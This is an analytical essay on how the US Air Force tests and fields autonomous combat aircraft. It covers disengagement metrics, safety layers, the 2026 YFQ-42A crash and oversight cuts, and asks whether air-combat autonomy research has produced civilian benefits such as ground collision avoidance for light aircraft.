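Javorsek thought the Air Force was trying to skip a stage. Car developers had taken 20 years to move from driver assistance towards full autonomy, using thousands of vehicles that covered hundreds of millions of miles with a person ready to take over. The Air Force was aiming straight for full autonomy with one main test aircraft, the X-62A, and very few flight hours.

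Javorsek proposed using whole squadrons of crewed aircraft to test autonomy, with a pilot in each aircraft monitoring the software. The Air Force would begin with small features that help the pilot and add more as each one was proven. One model was Auto GCAS. Another was Death Claw, which took over the last part of aiming a fighter's gun. The X-62A flew Death Claw in November 2017, and Javorsek reported large improvements in aiming and unanimous praise from the pilots.

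The squadrons would fly thousands of hours and track the hours per disengagement, as ACE had done. Even 5,000 hours without an accident would not rule out a rate of 60 accidents per 100,000 hours, 30 times the assumed rate for crewed fighters. But pilots disengage software much more often than they crash, so engineers would learn far more from disengagements over the same hours.

Javorsek also wanted testers to sort systems by how well they could predict or limit each system's behavior. His flowchart leads to four outcomes.

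| What engineers know about the system's outputs | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Physics predicts them, apart from ordinary random scatter | Test, and calculate the risk from averages |
| A rougher model predicts them, and they have a certain limit | Test, and base the risk on both the prediction and the limit |
| Nobody can predict them, but they have a certain limit | Test, and base the risk on the limit alone |
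| They have no certain limit | Redesign the system or the test first |

This is a sensible way to treat a pilot trained by machine learning, because it does not require engineers to predict every turn. Javorsek argued that nobody can fully predict a modern crewed jet either. The systems of a P-38, a Second World War fighter, worked mostly separately, but those of an F-35 affect each other in ways that testers cannot calculate from first principles.

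The difficulty is that "certain" in the flowchart means physically certain. If a CCA flying at 250 metres per second starts 20 kilometres from everyone else, it cannot reach them in less than 80 seconds, whatever its software does. This physical limit gives a controller time to act. When the CCA flies 30 metres from a fighter, the only limit is a safety layer made up of software and sensors. Under a strict reading of the flowchart, that test would have to be redesigned. Testers who accept the safety layer as a limit have to justify it separately.

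### What a disengagement measures

Hours per disengagement depends on the pilot as well as the software. Suppose a program makes ten dangerous mistakes and 90 harmless but surprising moves in 500 hours. A cautious pilot who switches it off all 100 times records five hours per disengagement. A relaxed pilot who ignores the harmless moves, catches eight of the dangerous mistakes and misses two records 62.5 hours. The second score is more than 12 times better, although the software is identical and the supervision is worse.

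A squadron that reports this number to its commanders has an incentive to raise it. The easiest way is to wait a little longer before taking over, which is dangerous close to another aircraft.

The mix of flying affects the score too. If software never needs correcting in cruise but needs it every two hours in close combat, 1,000 hours of cruise and ten of combat give five disengagements, or one every 202 hours. If the squadron flew only close combat, the same software would have one every two hours. Scores can therefore be compared only for the same kind of flying.

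Engineers can partly correct this by replaying every disengagement in a simulator to see what the software would have done next. They could then count only the cases that would have ended in a collision, a boundary violation or a shot at friendly forces. They would also have to search the remaining flight hours for mistakes the pilot missed.

Another weakness of the proposal is that a converted fighter differs from a CCA in its sensors, controls and weight, and carries a pilot who keeps a visual lookout. The six F-16s of the VENOM programme, a small version of what Javorsek wanted, should provide good evidence about software that chooses tactics, but much less about how a Fury handles.

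### Evidence from outside the flight record

Unlike flight testing, a proof about a small safety layer covers even commands that nobody has tried. But the proof holds only if the real aircraft behaves like the mathematical model, and the X-62A deviated slightly from its model at its g limits. Flight tests of a proven layer should therefore focus on checking the proof's assumptions, which takes far fewer flights than estimating a rare failure rate.

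Simulation offers almost unlimited trials. A million simulated encounters without a collision put an upper bound of three per million on the collision rate, but only in the simulation. If one real encounter in 1,000 involves a radio fault that the simulator leaves out, another million runs will not reveal it.

Testers can check a simulator by recording its predictions before a flight and comparing them with what happens. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges whether weapons work, recommends such comparisons in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat situation, but it rejected two test documents that fiscal year because the programmes had too few resources to validate their simulations.

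Spencer, an Air Force official who approves combinations of aircraft and weapons, hopes to replace much of the exhaustive flight testing with detailed modelling and comparisons to similar cases, according to Aerospace America. This works when the cases are similar, which can be hard to judge beforehand.

In an airworthiness review, engineers with the authority to refuse a flight use the combined evidence to judge whether a particular aircraft, in a stated configuration, is safe enough to fly within stated limits. They examine the structure, engine, controls and software, and what happens when each part fails. This can catch a missing backup or an untested loading condition that no statistic would show. Learned software is harder to assess because there is no settled method of certifying it. The review also does little to establish whether the aircraft will identify friendly forces correctly.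 Directive 3000.09 requires a separate review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons.

### Permissions that grow with the evidence

Since no single test can settle the question, the Air Force can limit what an aircraft may do until the evidence supports allowing more. McMullen's squadron at Eglin started with basic autonomous navigation and safety checks on its XQ-58s, moved on to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, and only then flew two XQ-58s with two crewed fighters. Anduril similarly carried inert weapons on its Fury before firing a live one.

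A reasonable sequence for flights near friendly aircraft would begin with a CCA alone in its airspace, then add a fighter in a separate altitude block, then let both manoeuvre in the same block, and leave close formation until last. Each successive step would require more evidence because there would be less room to recover from a failure before it caused an accident.

The conditions for expanding an aircraft's permissions should be written down before the tests begin, because a team under pressure may otherwise decide afterwards that a broken boundary was minor. The same document should list the conditions for reducing permissions, such as a change of sensor or an unexplained turn. Withdrawing a permission is hard once squadrons have built their tactics around it.

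### Software that changes faster than its record grows

The Air Force wants to update mission software often. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that Helfrich plans to field a basic version first and improve it continuously from operators' feedback.

If a fleet of 500 jets flies 100,000 hours a year and receives a software update every two weeks, each version collects about 3,800 hours. Even with no accidents in those hours, the true rate could be as high as 78 per 100,000 hours, about 39 times the assumed rate for crewed fighters. Continuing to fly at this pace won't solve the problem, because the count restarts with each update.

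If the flight software and the safety layer stay the same when the tactics are updated, their earlier hours still count as evidence. This is another good reason to put hard limits in the part that changes least. New tactics can still expose an old fault, for instance by demanding sharper turns at low speed than any earlier version did.

Before each release, engineers could run the new version through every recorded encounter, including all past failures, and examine each case where its behaviour changed. They could also count how often the safety layer had to intervene. A version that triggers it twice as often is worse, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A few jets could then test the update in flight, away from crewed aircraft, before the rest of the fleet received it. These steps would probably take longer than one night, so next-day corrections are realistic only for changes that cannot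 affect where the aircraft flies or what it targets.

### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The review traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation for the jet's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

The autopilot involved in the accident was new. Aviation Week reports that the company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours on its slower drones. The new one, designed for hard turns, had made only about 43 flights when the company's president, David Alexander, spoke at the Berlin air show some weeks after the accident. Even if all 43 flights had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as one flight in 15.

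Those 9.3 million hours were good evidence about a different autopilot on aircraft that hardly manoeuvre. A fighter autopilot also has to stop commands from overstressing the jet, and the right limits change with speed. The new autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements needed for a desired motion. If the model has the wrong weight or centre of gravity, the control movements will be wrong too. The company programmed the protective limits into the same autopilot, so one wrong number might have weakened both the control and its protection.

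The Air Force paused flights of this aircraft type for 45 days. General Atomics changed the software, and the Air Force's technical authorities endorsed the change after a joint review. The company's statement does not describe the tests that confirmed the repair. A jet's weight and balance change whenever it burns fuel or releases a missile, so a convincing retest would cover many loadings, not just the one the aircraft had when it crashed.

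Helfrich argued that the crash supported the programme's approach, which accepts risk in testing to avoid risk in combat. In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, he added that having two manufacturers let an exercise continue the same week with Anduril's YFQ-44A. He was right that a test range is the best place to find such a fault. But the programme lost an aircraft finding it, and the same fault could have killed someone if a fighter had been flying 30 metres away.

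### The exercises of 2026

The Experimental Operations Unit, which is based in Nevada and works out how to use CCAs, ran that exercise. It flew several sorties from Edwards to practise operating and supplying the jets in areas under threat, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* (2026). In work with the same unit, Anduril trained maintainers and operators within a week, and one maintainer working alone prepared a jet for its next flight. These results concern how quickly the jets can fly again more than how safely they fly near other aircraft.

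The unit also held a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force said the exercise took the aircraft beyond the usual flight-test setting, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

The four CCAs in December's Emerald Flag exercise flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to get there. Trevithick and Altman note that the Air Force needed special clearances because US rules restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly, and that crewed aircraft surely accompanied the jets. Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said in September that the exercise would be small. It would be the first live trial of the whole chain from order to simulated attack, and the first time CCAs joined older and newer fighters in one offensive mission.

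Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* (2026) describes four CCAs in their largest evaluations to date, which is probably the same event. The Air Force had announced no results by 5 December.

A small exercise can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If four jets fly ten sorties each, a fault that appears in one sortie out of ten has a 98.5% chance of showing up at least once. A fault that appears once in 1,000 sorties has a 4% chance. Emerald Flag could therefore show quickly that a display confuses pilots or that messages arrive late, but an absence of collisions would be very little evidence that the aircraft are safe to fly near friendly forces.

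The Air Force ordered the jets before it had this evidence. According to Air Force Materiel Command announcements, it awarded the production contracts on 17 June, less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight and almost six months before Emerald Flag.

### What the auditors found

The public record contains little independent assessment of CCAs. The DOT&E annual report for 2025 has no chapter on them, and neither does the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. DOT&E may still be overseeing the programme, but most of what outsiders know comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers.

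Of 26 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, DOT&E considered the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. In ten reports on individual systems, the office lacked the data to reach a full verdict. Where testing fell short, the reasons included missing operational tests before early fielding and test versions that differed from what troops received. A CCA whose software changes every few weeks could easily run into both problems.

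In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's civilian positions for air warfare fell from 14 to four within a month, then recovered to six by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some of the programmes no longer overseen had finished testing or ended.

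By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on the Pentagon's main fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare in particular. This matters for CCAs because jamming can disrupt collision avoidance, identification and orders at the same time.

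GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not report a case of this happening. It also recommended more frequent testing throughout development, supported by digital twins, which are computer models of a system that engineers keep updated with data from the real one. The Pentagon agreed and planned to revise its testing policies by the end of 2026. Such testing would suit software that changes often, provided somebody independent still checks the results.

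### Fielding early or waiting

The first argument for fielding early is that delay puts pilots at risk. Major US weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO, and until CCAs arrive, crewed fighters have to take the most dangerous positions. Hegseth said of the policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Operators also find problems that engineers miss, and pilots cannot learn to judge an aircraft without flying with it. Finally, only a large fleet can collect the hundreds of thousands of flight hours needed for statistical proof, so that proof cannot come before fielding.

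Those who favour waiting can argue that haste does not always save time. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes that GAO examined entered the fast-track route with immature technology, and several made little progress in maturing it. Faults also cost more to correct once a factory has built a hundred jets. The strongest objection is that an officer who accepts an untested aircraft to help its lead pilot also exposes every other crew in the area to the risk, and most of them had no say in the decision.

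Treating common and rare faults separately resolves much of the disagreement. A fault that occurs in one sortie out of 100 has a 95% chance of appearing within 300 sorties, which four jets flying once a day would complete in 75 days. Except in an emergency, fielding an aircraft near crewed fighters would be hard to justify before its current safety software has been flown on 300 sorties. Waiting for faults that occur once in 100,000 hours is impractical, so the Air Force has to guard against them with a checked safety layer and enough distance between aircraft.

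How long to wait therefore depends on the task. A CCA that patrols 20 kilometres ahead of its lead in its own altitude block could reasonably enter service after a few hundred successful sorties and a sound airworthiness review. Close formation is much riskier and has much less military benefit, so the Air Force could leave it out of the first operational version.

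## What air combat research offers other kinds of autonomy

Learned pilots are expensive to develop. DARPA's dogfighting programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), took tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of specialists, according to Search. Officials and researchers often justify such work partly by its value outside air combat. Military flight research has helped civil projects, mainly by providing collision avoidance software, test methods and aircraft, but there is little sign so far that learned pilots have helped them.

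### What the programmes claim

DARPA calls the dogfight ACE's "challenge problem", a hard task that researchers take on to make progress on a broader one. The broader task here, letting a pilot run a battle while software does the flying, is also military. After the 2023 dogfights, DARPA spoke of a foundation for "complex military and civilian applications" but named no civilian ones. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, went further, saying in Kohler's announcement that "every lesson we're learning applies to every task" that people could give an autonomous system.

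Highland and colleagues, who measured pilots' trust during live dogfights, suggest that their measures could help people "working with robots and automated trading". Singletary and colleagues, who flew the Guardrails safety filter on the X-62A, say the filter also suits "ground vehicles and legged robots" and quadrotors (small four-rotor drones).

Gray's "lessons" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

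| What might transfer | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | Another kind of machine uses it in regular service and has fewer accidents or does its job better | A simulation, or a list of possible uses |
| A test method | Another project adopts it and finds faults that its usual tests missed | Two projects happen to test in similar stages |
| A way to measure trust | It detects over-trust and under-trust in another job where researchers know how well the machine performs | Sensors pick up the same glances or heartbeats in another job |
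| Permission to fly learned software | A civil regulator approves a learned controller and relies on the military evidence | An experimental flight with a safety pilot aboard |

If a method worked on small robots before anyone used it in a jet, air combat research contributed little to its later success on other robots.

### From the F-16 to light aircraft

The longest series of transfers to other aircraft starts with Auto GCAS, which steers an F-16 away from the ground at the last moment. In 2011, NASA engineers were installing its software on a small remotely operated drone called DROID. Jack Ryan, the project's chief engineer, wanted to show that it would work on a "simple, hobby-grade" drone as well as on a fighter, according to sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You're Looking For?* (2011). Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) describes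 the drone banking hard after passing very close to a ridge. NASA later tried an improved version on a Cirrus SR22, a light aircraft, with the software running on a mobile device.

A light aircraft cannot pull up at 5 g as an F-16 does. Its autopilot generally stays below 2 g, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024). But a slow aircraft needs less force to change direction. At 60 metres per second, a 2-g pull-up bends the flight path upwards by about 9 degrees per second, about the same as a 5-g pull-up at 250 metres per second. A light aircraft has little spare power for climbing over a mountain, however, so NASA's version of Auto GCAS can also turn away from it.

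For years, NASA mostly offered private pilots the warnings without the automatic recovery. NASA (2015) said the software "could soon" reach a smartphone app or cockpit displays. EAA's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018) reports that the engineer Mark Skoog, who had overseen much of the F-16 work, was still presenting it as a warning system. In March 2022, NASA was looking for companies to license the software, according to its *Technology Transfer Opportunity* (2022).

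This left out the part that had made the difference on the F-16, where warnings alone had failed. Warnings have worked better on airliners. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* credits them with nearly eliminating such crashes among large carriers, but estimates that they still kill roughly 100 people a year across US aviation. In November 2026, a US safety committee was still warning private pilots about the problem, and named overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills as contributing factors (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). An automatic recovery system could save some of these pilots, but it might also encourage the same overreliance.

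### Why light aircraft still lack it

NASA adapted the automatic recovery as part of a software package called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). NASA says the team changed the F-16 algorithms to suit aircraft such as Cessnas but could not complete flight tests because of the pandemic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later sponsored two assessments of the ground collision avoidance software.

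LeClair and colleagues connected a terrain-avoidance system to a commercially available autopilot and flew it for 61.3 hours over 53 sorties. When they recreated real accidents, the system avoided the terrain. They found critical faults in the software but reported few needless interventions.

The other assessment, *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. The system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. Hook, Urban and colleagues also used recorded position data from more than 8,000 real flights, about 3,000 hours in all, to calculate when the software would have taken control. It would have done so needlessly at least once on over 30% of the flights, mostly near airports.

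That is at least one needless takeover about every hour and a quarter. At that rate, there would have been almost 50 in the 61 hours of test flying. The difference may come from different settings or different kinds of flying, and errors in the recorded positions caused some of the false activations. LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours of ordinary cruise over mountains. Even 61 hours without a nuisance activation could not show that a system meets this goal, since that result would still be consistent with a rate of one every 20 hours.

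Airports are difficult for this software because every normal landing is a descent towards the ground. A fighter's software can treat lowered wheels as a sign that the pilot means to land, but many light aircraft have fixed wheels, so EVAA uses a database of runways instead. Hook and colleagues found that EVAA would still have intervened in some practice emergency landings and in touch-and-goes, in which the pilot lands and immediately takes off again.

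To judge whether a system like this is worth having, LeClair and colleagues use a risk ratio:

risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it

The ratio's numerator includes collisions that the system causes. Suppose light aircraft would otherwise have 100 crashes into terrain. If the system prevents 98.5% of these but false activations cause five new crashes, the ratio is (1.5 + 5)/100, or 0.065. If needless takeovers annoy pilots into switching the system off on 80% of flights, and those flights are as risky as the rest, the ratio rises to about 0.81, so most of the benefit is lost.

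As of December 2026, there was no public sign that any certified light aircraft carried the automatic system. LeClair and colleagues blame past regulation, cost and technical limits, and their report only proposes a route to certification. The algorithm has flown on other kinds of aircraft but has not, as far as is known, entered civil service. In *Development of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for a General Aviation Aircraft*, Neidhardt, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) designed a version for a twin-engine Diamond DA-42 and put it in a simulator.

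Civil aviation accepts some automatic takeovers. Garmin Autoland, which can land an aircraft in an emergency, was on more than 2,500 aircraft by October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). It had only one recorded real activation, which went well. Autoland's job is easier in one respect, because it does not have to decide during every approach whether the pilot is about to crash. Code7700, an aviation website, has also described automatic recovery functions in new business jets. These products show a market for such protection, but they do not show that the technology came from fighters.

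The military test methods have transferred more clearly than the product. The team behind the FAA roadmap included test pilots and engineers who had worked on Auto GCAS for the F-16 and F-35. They reused Auto GCAS's three ranked rules and an Air Force measure called time safety margin, roughly how long a pilot has left to react before a crash is unavoidable. The 2016 paper they cite for this measure is by Gray, the test pilot who made the sweeping claim about ACE. He can therefore point to a real case of transfer, but it came from ordinary flight testing, not from work on machine-learned pilots.

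### Helicopters that NASA could borrow

DARPA's Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) programme developed add-on automation for existing aircraft. It funded MATRIX, software from the helicopter maker Sikorsky. In February 2022, a Black Hawk with this software flew for 30 minutes with nobody aboard, according to DARPA's *ALIAS*.

To test automation for future air taxis, NASA loaded five of its own software systems into two experimental Sikorsky helicopters that already had the MATRIX automation. Adam Yingling, who led the work, said the partnership let the agency do this testing "much earlier than we originally anticipated", NASA reported.

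One of the systems was ACAS Xr, a version of the civil collision avoidance system ACAS X for helicopters. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes 33 planned encounters over Long Island Sound in October 2023. One helicopter carried ACAS Xr, while the other broadcast its position but did not try to avoid the first. In 12 of the encounters, the first helicopter was meant to fly the avoidance manoeuvre by itself. EVAA then had one second to turn each ACAS Xr instruction into a path the flight computer could follow.

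The pilots never overrode an instruction, an improvement on an earlier simulator study. But they found several instructions unacceptable, and at low speed the system gave no spoken alert when the helicopter needed to accelerate. The planned paths also kept the two helicopters apart, by about 370 metres if they were at the same height. As with the early tests of Auto ACAS, the lack of collisions is therefore weak evidence of how many the system would prevent.

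NASA clearly gained from DARPA's investment. Without having to build them, it got two aircraft that could accept commands from outside software, with safety pilots who could take over. It used them mostly to test civil technology. EVAA derives from a fighter system, but in these tests it only translated instructions and did not check for terrain.

ALIAS is also weak evidence for the value of dogfighting, because it automated utility helicopters. Its main customer so far is also military. DARPA (2026) announced in March that the US Army had received an experimental Black Hawk with MATRIX for further testing. DARPA illustrates the programme with an artist's concept of uncrewed helicopters dropping water on a wildfire.

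### A safety filter that came from robotics

The Guardrails filter flew on quadrotors before the X-62A. Singletary and colleagues report that it stopped a quadrotor travelling at over 100 kilometres per hour before it could cross a virtual fence. Related filters had already worked on four-legged and hopping robots. Andrew Singletary, the lead author, runs a company that sells safety software for robots. So the method mainly moved from robotics to the fighter, and the jet tests were partly a demonstration of how widely it could be used.

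Those tests may still help robot engineers. They showed that the filter could work on a large, fast machine with a simplified mathematical model, and they exposed a mismatch between that model and the real aircraft at the g limit. However, there is no public record of an engineer changing a robot because of either result.

The formula for blending two commands is the same on any machine, but each machine needs its own backup manoeuvre. A quadrotor can brake and hover, which takes about 40 metres from 100 kilometres per hour at 1 g. The jet's backup is a half-circle that may be several kilometres wide. A walking robot that froze mid-step would fall over, so it might need to take another step before standing still. A car that stopped in its lane on a motorway could cause the crash that the filter is supposed to prevent. Finding a safe backup and proving that the machine can always reach it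 is usually the hardest part.

### What has come of Air Combat Evolution

There is no public record of a civil aircraft, robot or trading system that uses ACE's results. The named uses are military. Search expects ACE's lessons to go to DARPA's AIR programme, which is for fights between groups of aircraft, and to the Air Force's VENOM F-16s.

After three years, DARPA's "civilian applications" remain a prediction. Three years is a short time, however. Auto GCAS entered service in 2014, and ten years later its civil version had only a proposed route to certification. Companies may also have used what they learned from ACE without announcing it.

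The flying skills of these learned pilots are the least likely part to transfer, because learning to get behind an F-16 does not teach a network how to carry passengers. The training methods are more general, but they mostly came from outside air combat. One ACE team used a type of neural network that MIT researchers have also trained to navigate a field from images. According to Search, conclusions from simulations of small drones would probably not hold for fighters, because the two differ so much in speed and manoeuvrability. For the same reason, conclusions about fighters may not hold for small drones.

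Nobody appears to have tried the trust measures from the dogfights on robot operators or traders. The measures need more work even for fighter pilots, because they do not yet separate over-trust from under-trust. Parts of the method would also have to change for other uses. A pilot who looks out of the window is probably checking on the autonomy, but a trader uses the same few screens for everything, so a glance is harder to interpret. An automated trading program can also place thousands of orders before its supervisor checks any of them.

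Kohler writes that machine learning had been "historically prohibited" in this kind of flying because of the risk. ACE showed the Air Force a way to permit it, with a safety pilot who could switch it off. A civil regulator needs more than that before it lets an aircraft carry passengers. Even the civil version of Auto GCAS would not set a precedent for a learned pilot. LeClair and colleagues base their case for it on its being deterministic, with clear rules that engineers can test one by one, and a learned pilot has no such rules.

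NASA addresses this problem by keeping the safety functions separate from the learning software. According to NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project*, the learning software could then meet a lower certification standard. The same reasoning supports run-time assurance on a CCA, and it is probably the most useful idea the two fields share. The project's other possible uses, which include submersibles, railways and deep space exploration, are much more speculative.

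### Whether a dogfight is a good test problem

A dogfight is simpler than many civilian jobs in several ways. It involves two aircraft, lasts a few minutes and takes place in almost empty air. Search's simulation describes an F-16's motion with 13 equations, but no equations describe what a child beside a road will do next. A junction with a total of 20 cars, cyclists and pedestrians has 190 pairs that could collide, compared with one pair in a dogfight. A dogfight is also easy to score because it has a winner, while the people a household robot serves may disagree about what a good job looks like.

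The X-62A tests were simpler still. Search notes that they lacked realistic sensors, jamming and uncooperative opponents. The learned pilot received fewer than 100 numbers about its adversary, whereas real sensors might deliver megabits every second. The infrared intercepts of 2026 answered part of this criticism, but the crews were still cooperating. Recognising what is nearby is a large part of the problem for a delivery robot or a self-driving car, and the 2023 dogfights hardly tested it.

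Defenders of dogfighting as a research task can reply that fast, risky work exposes some faults early. If a command arrives a tenth of a second late, two jets closing at 500 metres per second are 50 metres closer together. A delivery robot at walking pace would travel only about 15 centimetres in that time, and its engineers might never notice the delay. Because of the danger, a team also has to install a safety switch, write down the system's limits and test in stages, which would be good practice for slower machines too.

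This reply holds for faults in timing and control. But a five-minute fight will not reveal a sensor that drifts over eight hours, or a robot that works well until it encounters a glass door. A slow machine in a crowded place needs its own demanding tests, and success in a dogfight does not justify shortening them.

A safety layer is also independent of the task. A filter that keeps a jet above a certain height works the same way whether the jet is fighting or delivering medicine. But a safety layer depends on the machine, its sensors and its surroundings, which usually change with the task.

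All these organisations have a financial reason to claim broad benefits. DARPA has to justify its budget, university teams need grants, and some of NASA's descriptions are advertisements for licences. One of these advertisements suggests that ground collision software could be adapted for cars, satellites and marine charts. Such claims may still be true, but anyone can list possible uses without testing them. A claim deserves more weight when it is backed by a test on a specific machine and a reported result, as in the reports on light aircraft and helicopters.

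### Civilian benefits and weapons

There is also an ethical objection, which would remain even if every claim of civilian benefit were true. When DARPA launched ACE in 2019, Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen in a Dogfight* noted the arms control community's concern about "lethal autonomy". Talk of air taxis and firefighting can make such research easier to accept. An engineer who would refuse to work on a weapon may agree to work on "trusted autonomy", and a voter may never ask what the software is for. A government that wanted safer light aircraft could fund that work directly, and would probably get more of it for the money.

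One reply is that making weapons research safer is valuable even if it doesn't help robots or air taxis. If air forces are going to fly autonomous combat aircraft anyway, better collision avoidance and more careful identification will save pilots and perhaps civilians on the ground. But an aircraft that is safer for its own side is also easier to use, so a commander may send it on attacks that would have seemed too risky before.

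Safer testing is a good reason to do the research carefully once a country has decided to build these aircraft, but it does not settle whether the country should build them. Civilian benefits can also count in that decision, in proportion to the evidence for them. The benefits shown so far are some test methods, borrowed helicopters and a ground collision avoidance system that light aircraft still do not carry.
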